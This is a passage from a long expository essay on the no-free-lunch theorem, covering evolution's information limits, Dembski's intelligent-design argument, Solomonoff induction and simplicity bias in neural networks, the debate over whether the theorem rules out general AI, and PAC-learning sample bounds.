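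The difference comes from the source of variation among children. Selection works only if children differ, but once most bits are good, most mutations are harmful, so variation from mutation lowers the average number of good bits. Recombination produces variation without lowering that average. Some children get more than their share of the good bits and some get fewer, with a typical spread of the order of √*G*, and selection keeps the children with more.

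MacKay's higher figure is optimistic because his model assumes that the bits contribute to fitness independently and reshuffle freely, and that survival depends only on fitness. In nature, genes interact, neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, and many fit animals die in accidents.

Yudkowsky had argued for a much lower limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two out of every four offspring survive, he reasoned, selection supplies at most one bit per generation. If copying introduces one error per 10<sup>8</sup> bases per generation, that one bit is just enough to offset the errors in a genome with 10<sup>8</sup> meaningful bases. At two bits per base, no mammal's genome could then hold more than about 25 megabytes of useful information.

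He later withdrew the argument, writing that computer simulations had not supported the mathematics, though he still thought that some limit of this kind probably exists. MacKay's comparison shows the mistake. With recombination, some offspring inherit many harmful mutations by chance, and a single death can remove many of them. One bit per generation is therefore about right for MacKay's copying population, but not for mammals.

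Another of Yudkowsky's posts from that month, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives a figure that the correction doesn't change. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or nearly 20,000 years in humans. This is compatible with thousands of bits per generation because recombination lets a great many genes spread at the same time.

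### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that unguided evolution can't produce complex organisms. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), he reasons that evolutionary search is no better than blind search when averaged over all fitness functions, and that blind search has no realistic chance of finding anything as complex as a living thing. He concludes that where evolution does succeed, an intelligence must have supplied a suitable fitness function.

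Critics of Dembski's argument can accept that the theorem applies to evolutionary algorithms, as Elsberry (2001), one of the most persistent, did in a newsgroup reply. The problem is that Dembski averages over all possible fitness functions. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), Olle Häggström asked what biology would be like if all of them were equally likely. Neighbouring genomes would have unrelated fitness, so changing a single DNA letter would be as dangerous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. But every human baby carries dozens of new mutations, and most babies are fine, so the fitness functions that organisms face are very different from the typical function in Dembski's average.

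Wolpert reviewed the book under the title *William Dembski's Treatment of the No Free Lunch Theorems Is Written in Jello*. He complained that Dembski never properly specified the quantities in the theorems. He also objected that species don't search a fixed fitness function, because each one changes the conditions for the others, and that recent results suggested the theorems fail in such cases. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* later weakened this second objection. It found that the exception depends on there being a champion, and that the tie between search methods still holds for the usual kind of biological co-evolution, which has none. The complaint about vagueness is still valid, as is Häggström's point, which doesn't rely on co-evolution.

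Dembski grants, in *Fitness among competitive agents*, that evolutionary computation "is capable of doing better than blind search", and asks where its power comes from. For organisms, much of it comes from chemistry. A protein with one altered amino acid usually folds into nearly the same shape and does nearly the same job, so a working genome tends to have other working genomes a few mutations away. The theorem doesn't explain why the laws of nature are so orderly. It describes what would happen if every fitness function were equally likely, but gives no reason to expect that they would be in a world without a designer.

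## Why a preference for simple explanations escapes the theorem, and what it assumes

Wolpert's average treats every unseen label as a coin toss, which is a very strong belief that the world lacks patterns, even though it sounds like assuming nothing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that on this view a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, points out that someone who takes this view of an endless sequence of zeros and ones must assign probability 1 to the claim that no computer program could generate it.

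### Almost every function is noise

Kolmogorov complexity makes the word "pattern" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces an object. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

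Fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of *n* bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits in total. A program that shortens one of them by more than ten bits can be at most *n* − 11 bits long. There are only 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> − 1 programs that short, and each prints at most one string. A better compression method can't change this, because there would still be too few short programs.

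A target function that gives each input one of two labels can be written as a string with one bit per input. If there are a thousand inputs, fewer than one function in 10<sup>30</sup> has a description more than 100 bits shorter than a plain list of its labels. Almost all the functions in Wolpert's average therefore have no pattern to find.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this into their own no-free-lunch theorem. Their proof uses the fact that a program that predicts labels can also be used to compress them. Suppose a program gets 90 per cent of 10,000 yes/no labels right. Recording only its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label instead of one, which saves about 5,300 bits in total. But random labels can almost never be compressed, so the program itself must be at least roughly 5,300 bits long, which means it has memorised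 the labels and will be no use on new ones.

Real data compress much better than random data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same data compressed only to 837 megabytes after being randomly shuffled. By their calculation, the chance of random data compressing as well as the reviews did is far below one in 10<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>.

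### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this branch of mathematics, proposed a prior that favours short programs. Imagine feeding random coin tosses, as if they were a program, to a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup>

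The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. Each program marks its own end, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the weight of the programs that continue *x* with a 1 with the weight of those that continue it with a 0.

Suppose a learner sees the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the shortest program for doubling is ten bits shorter than the shortest one for the circle rule. Doubling then has about 1,000 times the weight, so the learner predicts 32 with high confidence. If 31 appears instead, the learner rules out every program that printed 32, and the circle rule can then have the most weight.

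If a program generates the sequence without any randomness, the learner makes at most *K* mistakes, however long the sequence runs, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest such program. That program starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> and is never eliminated, because its predictions are always right. The learner always guesses the bit with more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so it can halve at most *K* times.

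Many processes have some randomness, and then even someone who knows the true probabilities will sometimes guess wrong. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restates, compares the learner with that person:

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*(*μ*)

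Here *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the learner's probability that bit *t* will be a 1, and *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the true probability, both given the earlier bits. E is the average over the sequences the process might produce, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the limit as −½ ln *P*(*μ*), where *P*(*μ*) is the prior weight of the true process. When that weight is 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, the limit equals (ln 2)/2 times *K*(*μ*).

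For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 347, even over an infinite sequence. The learner's probabilities could be off by ten percentage points about 35,000 times on average, but not forever. A finite limit exists for every process whose probabilities a program can compute, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which process it faces. If the world is simple as well as computable, the learner needs only a few errors to predict it well.

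"Few" is relative to the length of the program, which can be very long. A directory of 1,000 randomly assigned ten-digit phone numbers is computable, but it contains about 33,000 bits that no preference for simplicity can predict. Seeing 900 of the numbers doesn't help predict the other 100.

The theorem also limits the learner's errors rather than the number of observations it needs, and as Lattimore and Hutter note, it doesn't show when the errors will come. A short program can print a million zeros and then switch to ones. The learner will predict the zeros almost perfectly and then get the switch wrong. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the error still to come after a learner has seen a string *x*. Its bounds need an extra term besides the complexity of the true process given *x*, and in one version that term is the complexity of the length of *x*. Marcus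 Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's theorem as the key result that justifies the method for *long* sequences of low complexity, so a short sequence may end before the guarantee becomes useful.

A newer result concerns sequences that are only partly predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11 00, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits could be anything. Solomonoff's theorem covers the whole sequence if those other bits come from coin tosses, but it doesn't apply if they don't come from any computable process. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had already shown that the learner's errors on the repeated bits still shrink to zero in that case. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, find that the bound on the total squared error then grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's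 program. If the bound doubled with each bit, it would be about a million for a 20-bit program, compared with about seven under Solomonoff's formula. They prove a much better bound, polynomial in the program's length, for patterns that work as a classification rule and that a program can compute within a fixed time limit. So a simple rule may be much harder to learn inside a messy stream of data than on its own.

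### What no real learner can do

Nobody can build Solomonoff's learner, because no program can calculate its prior. The obvious method, running every program to see which ones print the data, fails because some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them in advance. Running all programs for longer and longer eventually finds the shortest one that prints a given string, but nobody can be sure when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the same string. Lattimore and Hutter suggest ordinary compression software as a substitute, and report that such approximations have had some success.

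The prior also depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if it comes with a translator, so an object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most about the length of a translator. Lattimore and Hutter expect constants of this kind to be about 100 to 500 bits for a natural choice of language. That is negligible for a gigabyte of data, but 100 bits correspond to a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> in prior weight, so the choice of language can determine the prediction when the data is only the first few terms of a sequence. Someone could design a language in which the circle rule takes one bit to write, and a learner using it would predict 31 at the first attempt.

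Learners that a computer *can* run face a further limit, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963. For any such learner, there is a sequence that it always predicts wrongly, because each term is the opposite of what the learner predicts from the terms before it. A computer can generate this sequence by running the learner, so a second learner that contains a copy of the first can predict it perfectly. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that there can't be a "cleverest learning machine".

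Belot also compares how many sequences a learner can and can't master. Suppose a learner masters a sequence if it predicts every bit correctly from some point on. The learner's predictions then determine every bit after that point, so there is at most one such sequence for each finite beginning. These sequences fit in a numbered list, whereas the set of all infinite sequences is too large for one. If the learner and the sequence must both be computable, the sequences it masters and those it doesn't each fit in a numbered list, but Belot shows that the ones it masters are still incomparably rarer in a technical sense.

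Solomonoff's learner escapes Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable, and the sequence that would defeat it isn't computable either. For real learners, the argument rules out a perfect general method but is weak evidence about how well they can learn ordinary subjects, because a sequence that defeats a learner this way has to track its every prediction. The weather doesn't track a learner's predictions, but an opponent with a copy of the learner might.

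### From sequences to labelled examples

Solomonoff's learner finds out after each guess whether it was right. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning covers a harder case, where the learner sees some labels and then must predict the rest without further feedback. Lattimore and Hutter first show that if simple target functions are more likely, in Solomonoff's sense, some learner has an expected error below one half. They call this result "extremely weak" because the error might be only slightly below one half.

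Their stronger result is about a learner that picks the simplest labelling of all the inputs that agrees with the labels it has seen. If the examples are a random and fairly small share of a large, easily described set of inputs, its error on the rest is at most roughly

2*K* / *m*

where *K* is the complexity of the true rule and *m* is the number of examples. Leaving the constants aside, a 500-bit rule and a million examples give an error of at most 0.1 per cent. With a thousand examples the limit is 100 per cent, which is no guarantee at all. Even an ideal preference for simplicity, then, comes with no promise of learning a moderately complicated rule from a few examples.

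The examples also have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the 16 strings of four bits, each labelled with its own first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight in numerical order, 0000 to 0111, sees eight zeros. The simplest explanation is that every label is zero, and it is wrong about all the others. If a coin toss had decided which strings the learner saw, it would very likely have found the rule. (With so few strings, the choice of language could upset this, so the example is really about larger versions of the same problem.)

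### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

This matters little in practice unless real learners prefer simple explanations. In a paper first released in 2023, Goldblum and colleagues looked for this preference in neural networks. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a picture, with one pixel for each entry. They then trained a small image-recognition network on the pictures. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for a table, yet the network still predicted new cases well.

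To explain this, they used a bound that applies to any model chosen from a list with prior weights fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *K* is the length of the model's description in bits. In practice *K* can be the size of the compressed file that stores the network. For a file of 1,000 bytes, 100,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the gap is at most about 17 percentage points. With a million examples it is about 5. To get small files, Goldblum and colleagues let training adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers per network. The resulting limits came close to the measured errors, so the networks' compressibility accounts for most of their success on these tables. The experiment doesn't show that an image network is a good choice for tables, or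 that it needs no more examples than a method designed for them.

In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by small formulas, which were built from 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

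GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, which presumably contained many simple sequences. So the researchers also generated strings from untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, whose parameters were still random. For strings of ten symbols, each a 0 or a 1, they defined complexity as the length of the block that repeats, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced the simpler strings exponentially more often, and trained networks had an even stronger tendency to do so. In a further test with 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source, both trained and untrained networks produced simpler strings on average than coin tossing would.

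This is good evidence that some preference for simplicity is part of the network's design. It is weaker evidence that the preference resembles Solomonoff's, because repetition is only one kind of simplicity. A short program can also generate the digits of π, but nothing in these experiments suggests that an untrained network would tend to produce them.

Wilson's 2025 follow-up, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a "soft inductive bias", meaning that a learner should allow all hypotheses but mildly favour the simple ones. The learner that considered only polynomials of degree four or less could never learn doubling. A softer version would give doubling a low weight, which enough data would overcome.

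Wilson tested the idea by fitting three data sets with a polynomial of degree 2, an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with each higher power. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on every data set, however much data there was. It behaved like a simple curve when there were few points, and used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. He also cites work in which networks with a soft preference for a symmetry, such as rotation, did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

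### Whether simplicity needs a defence

Wolpert objects that work like Lattimore and Hutter's "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior", which is completely consistent with his theorem. Lattimore and Hutter grant that favouring simplicity is a bias, but reply that it is a universal one, because it doesn't favour one kind of structure over another. That reply works better for large amounts of data than for small ones, because the choice of language can matter a lot when data are scarce.

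Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand behind the exchange for a single assumption about the world that would justify all learning. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that every inference from data needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. On their view, most standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a hypothesis class or prior that the user supplies. Learning theorists can then prove that a method does nearly as well as the model allows. The reasons for choosing the model come from what people know about the particular subject.

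This describes scientific practice better than a general principle that nature is simple does. A doctor testing a drug relies on assumptions about patients and doses, not about nature as a whole. But knowledge of the subject came from earlier learning, which also relied on assumptions, and those need justifying too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises a newer objection to explanations of why large networks generalise even when they fit their training data perfectly. Classical learning theory proves that a small enough *class* of hypotheses protects against being misled by the training data. According to the newer explanations, training picks a simple *individual* hypothesis out of an enormous class. The paper argues that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new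 cases, and that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of good method.

The bound that Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson use gives a stronger guarantee to a model with a shorter description, but as Wilson says, it holds for any prior, so it isn't the counterexample it appears to be. Someone could invent a code that gives short descriptions to a few thousand convoluted hypotheses, and if one of those fitted the data, it would get the same guarantee. The guarantee holds because only a few hypotheses can have short descriptions and because we choose the code before seeing the data. The bound can't explain why hypotheses that are simple for people and networks so often fit the data. That depends on both the world and the networks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that it needs its own explanation.

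Everyone in this dispute accepts the mathematics and agrees that learning works in practice. They disagree about whether anything beyond past success supports the preference for simplicity, and about whether "simplicity" in Kolmogorov's sense is the right name for what networks favour. Evidence can at least bear on the second question. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do too little computation per input to carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well. They cite experiments in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems, whose solutions contain solutions to smaller versions of the same problem. A learner with Solomonoff's prior would have found these problems easy.

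## Whether the theorem rules out general or superhuman AI

Dembski used the theorem to argue against evolution, and several AI researchers have used it to argue against the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in a 2017 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

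The argument runs like this:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning or search does better than any other.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than other methods over all possible problems.
3. Therefore general intelligence is impossible.

That is the strong form of the claim. The weak form is only that every system is specialised, so a gain in one area means some loss in another. People who start with the strong form often end up defending the weak one.

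In a 2022 podcast interview quoted in *Response to Blake Richards*, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, said that an AI "literally good at anything" is a proven impossibility. He then pointed out that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones nobody wants done, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about. For those he relied on experience. Language models transferred well to other language tasks, but he had seen no convincing transfer to everything else. He doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, invent materials and chat about somebody's grandmother.

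In 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel didn't want to rest his case on the mathematics either, and proposed a looser principle. An organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it couldn't exist, and Hoel thought the same of a superintelligence. He later added that he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

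Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of the idea of general intelligence. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him calling the concept "complete BS" and saying that there are many mathematical arguments against it. But in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

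### The strong form and a biased coin

The strong form fails at its second step. AISafety.info, an introductory website, gives the standard reply that an AGI has to do well only in our universe, so the poor performance the theorem requires elsewhere can occur in universes that don't exist. In a harsher response to Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random problems, and thought it useless for showing the limits of AI.

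Yudkowsky's reply explains the point with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule, an old formula for predicting such a coin, says that after *M* heads and *N* tails the probability of heads on the next flip is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

One forecaster's probability of heads starts at one half, rises to five sixths after four heads in a row, and settles near the coin's true frequency, whatever that is. A second forecaster always gives 73 per cent, and a third always gives 50 per cent.

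A standard way to score them is to charge log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits for each flip, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the side that came up. Saying 50 per cent therefore always costs one bit. Over 1,000 flips, the average totals are as follows (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Fair coin | 73 per cent heads | 7 per cent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
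| Always says 73 per cent | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

The fair-coin column corresponds to the theorem's uniform average. Laplace's rule does about 4 bits worse there than a forecaster who ignores the data, but 629 bits better on the coin that rarely lands heads. That gain barely affects the uniform average because lopsided sequences are so rare. Fewer than one in 10<sup>47</sup> contains 730 or more heads.

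Yudkowsky uses the example to rank predictors by generality. Laplace's rule works for more kinds of coin than the 73 per cent rule does. A person can find patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as the repetition in HTTHTTHTT. Solomonoff's learner, if anyone could build it, would find any pattern that a short enough program generates. None of them has to do much worse when there is no pattern to find.

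A sceptic about induction could reject this ranking, because it relies on past experience of the real world. But Chollet and LeCun aren't sceptics about induction, and if they were, they couldn't use their observation that all known intelligences are specialised as evidence about future machines.

The strong form also proves too much, because it applies to brains as well as computers. Averaged over all possible problems, humans do no better than chimpanzees, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky asks why an argument against superhuman AI wouldn't also rule out this gap. Chollet would presumably answer that humans aren't general either, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. But in that case humans invented nuclear weapons without generality in his sense, so it's hard to see why a machine's lack of it should reassure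 anyone.

In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point with a larger example. Human researchers together run hundreds of thousands of experiments at once and publish millions of papers a year. Since this already happens, no theorem can rule it out, and the no-free-lunch theorem can't rule out a single AI system doing the same work.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

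In December 2025 LeCun repeated his claim on a podcast that human generality is an illusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the kind of data it learns from, but he objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

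Hassabis explained generality through the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. He said a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

The claim that an approximate Turing machine can learn any pattern, given enough data, is too strong if taken literally. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn any pattern, and Putnam's argument shows that no learner a computer can run will learn to predict every computable sequence, however much data it gets. Being an approximate Turing machine also doesn't show that a system learns well, since a cheap laptop is one too. And the claim doesn't address whether an AI could master a subject from little data, because it assumes the AI has enough.

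Hassabis had a better argument about chess, LeCun's favourite example. LeCun says that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that abilities selected for a few purposes can extend to many others in our world. The theorem can't count against this evidence, because it averages uniformly over all possible problems, and under that average no ability would extend to new problems.

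LeCun's chess example doesn't support a ceiling on AI at the human level. If humans play badly because their memories are small, a machine with a larger memory could play better, and chess programs have done so for decades.

### The 2026 case for specialisation

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). In reply to Hassabis, they argue that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

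Some critics use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which adds up how well a system achieves goals across all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, much as Solomonoff's prior does, so the uniform average behind the theorem doesn't apply. A separate objection is that the definition may be unworkable, since no real machine has the resources to do well in so many environments.

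Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should do better. But each task's share approaches zero only if the energy is divided equally. A system could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after, and so on, which would leave some for every task, though very little for most.

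More importantly, learning one skill can help with many tasks. A child who learns to read becomes better at history, chemistry and following recipes. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can hurt when they compete for the same parameters, an effect called negative transfer. How often shared training helps more than it hurts is an empirical question.

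They have a stronger case when they say that an AI asked both to predict the shapes of proteins and to fold laundry is unlikely to beat the best protein specialist at proteins. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did well partly because its designers built it for that one job. Even on this point, they allow an exception for a broad system that contains a specialist.

In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This proposal offers little reassurance to anyone who hoped the theorem would rule out dangerous AI, because most people who worry about AGI would also be alarmed by a machine that could quickly learn to beat people at anything people do.

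### Specialists at equal cost

The weak form makes sense once the scarce resource is specified. The essay *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* suggests fixing a system's size, training time or budget. For any problem that a general method solves, a system that spent the same resources on that problem alone could then probably do better. As the essay says, this is no longer the original theorem, and it doesn't establish how much better the specialized system would be.

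A specialist's advantage over a general system can be small. In the coin example, the forecaster who knew the 73 per cent figure in advance beat Laplace's rule by only about 4 bits over 1,000 flips, and did far worse than the rule on the other two coins. Once a general system does arithmetic without mistakes, a specialist can't be more accurate at it, though it can still be cheaper or faster.

A commenter on the essay gives an example from chess. A chess program can store a table of good opening moves, which gives it an advantage over a general game-playing program with the same computing power. But somebody had to work out the table, and a general program that knows the rules could do that work itself before the game and then play equally well. There are too many possible games for it to prepare tables for all of them, but it could prepare them for the games it expects to play.

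A developer could also put many specialists into one system. The system would need more storage, but it wouldn't have to run every specialist for every question. Some large models already do something similar, sending each input to a few specialised groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a concession to specialisation. Richards had wondered whether a collection of cooperating specialists should count as an AGI, and Byrnes answers that it absolutely should. This part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. If the collection can do the work of a whole research institute, it matters little for AI risk whether one network does everything.

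Byrnes's main answer to Richards is that a general AI doesn't need every skill in advance. If asked to fold proteins, it could download AlphaFold, or read the literature and invent something like it. He imagines giving the young John von Neumann, an exceptionally versatile mathematician, a computing cluster, the scientific literature and 30 years. Von Neumann might build a protein-folding program. Given another 30 years, a laboratory and money for technicians, he might build a robot to direct traffic. The two tasks have almost nothing in common, but working out what system each one needs and building it takes much the same ability. Byrnes says only "maybe" about each project, but he adds that an AI could copy itself, train colleagues with other talents and think perhaps a hundred times faster.

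This reply also deals with Hoel's impossible organism. Humans can't survive the heat and pressure at a deep-sea vent, but they can build a submarine that visits one. Building tools still doesn't remove the need for data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Without those measurements, a machine as capable as von Neumann would have had to start by making them in the laboratory.

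A trade-off between abilities limits a system only if it already gets the most out of its resources, and there is little reason to think that humans do. Much of the human brain evolved for seeing, running and throwing, which a designer could leave out. An AI can also use far more power than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much as five million brains, although chips may well use that power less efficiently, so the ratio doesn't measure intelligence. The weak form would limit AI to the human level only if humans were already close to the best that any physical system could do, and nothing in the theorem supports that.

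Chollet's essay has other arguments that don't need the theorem. He thinks that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that a better brain alone would soon run into other limits. Yudkowsky accepts that any system needs some experience to get from a broad prior to a particular problem, but denies that it must need a lot. He points to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself. This is a good counterexample to the claim that mastery needs a culture of other players, but poor evidence that mastery is possible with little data. The program knew the exact rules of Go and could generate as many games as it had time for, whereas nobody has exact rules for how a new drug will affect patients.

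### What the theorem does imply

The useful lesson of the theorem is that capability always depends on a prior that fits the domain. Chollet suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not even learn to use the eight limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's motor area might be like the forecaster who always says 73 per cent and cannot learn anything else. He added that it might instead be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73 per cent but can revise its estimate as new flips come in.

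In the coin example, how much such a head start helps depends on the coin's true bias. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the forecast is right from the first flip. If the true figure is 7 per cent, the forecast will typically still be about 13 per cent after 1,000 flips, when the plain version of Laplace's rule is very close to 7 per cent.

An AI can get a prior that fits its problem only from design, earlier data or search. People designed the sliding window used in image-recognition networks. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes how scientists can use earlier data when an experiment supplies little, by starting from a model trained on plenty of data from other sources and then adjusting it. Evolution found the human brain by search. AI systems that redesigned their own learning methods, as Forethought expects, would also be searching, and would need some way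 to tell which new methods were better.

An AI that becomes an expert virologist after a few new observations wouldn't violate any theorem, because it might already have read most of what virologists have written. But it couldn't learn from reading how a particular virus behaves if that doesn't follow from anything people have recorded.

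## How many observations and experiments a learner needs

A learner has to observe a virus to learn what nobody has recorded about it. Learning theory can give the number of observations the learner needs for a given hypothesis class, accuracy and acceptable risk of failure.

The standard framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it must produce a rule whose error on new examples is at most *ε*. If the true rule belongs to a finite hypothesis class *H*, then, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show, the learner can pick any rule in *H* that fits all its examples, provided it has seen at least

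(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

of them. The proof is short. A rule with an error above *ε* agrees with a random example with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so it survives *m* examples with probability less than (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−*εm*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*| e<sup>−*εm*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

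With 2<sup>1000</sup> hypotheses, a permitted error of 1 per cent and a 1 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives (693 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. If every observation halved the number of remaining hypotheses, 1,000 would be enough. Learning from random examples takes more because they eliminate nearly correct hypotheses slowly. A hypothesis that is wrong 2 per cent of the time disagrees with only one example in fifty.

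The number of examples a learner needs depends much more on the permitted error than on the permitted risk of failure. Reducing the risk of failure from 1 per cent to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples, while reducing the permitted error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies the total by ten. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds 69 examples.

A better prior can reduce the number of examples needed by shrinking the class. If background knowledge leaves only 2<sup>100</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> hypotheses, about 7,400 examples are enough. The learner can also keep all the hypotheses and fix a prior weight for each in advance. The same proof then works with ln(1/*P*) in place of ln |*H*|, where *P* is the weight of the hypothesis the learner ends up choosing. If that weight is 2<sup>−100</sup>, about 7,400 examples are enough even with the larger class.

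### VC dimension and the limit for every learner

The finite-class formula can greatly overstate how many examples a learner needs. Suppose bars of an alloy fail above some unknown temperature, and each hypothesis is a different threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the formula gives no finite answer. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/*δ*)/*ε* random examples are enough, which is 530 for 1 per cent error and a 1 per cent risk of exceeding that error. Only the hottest bar that survived and the coolest one that failed matter, and with 530 examples both are probably close to the threshold.

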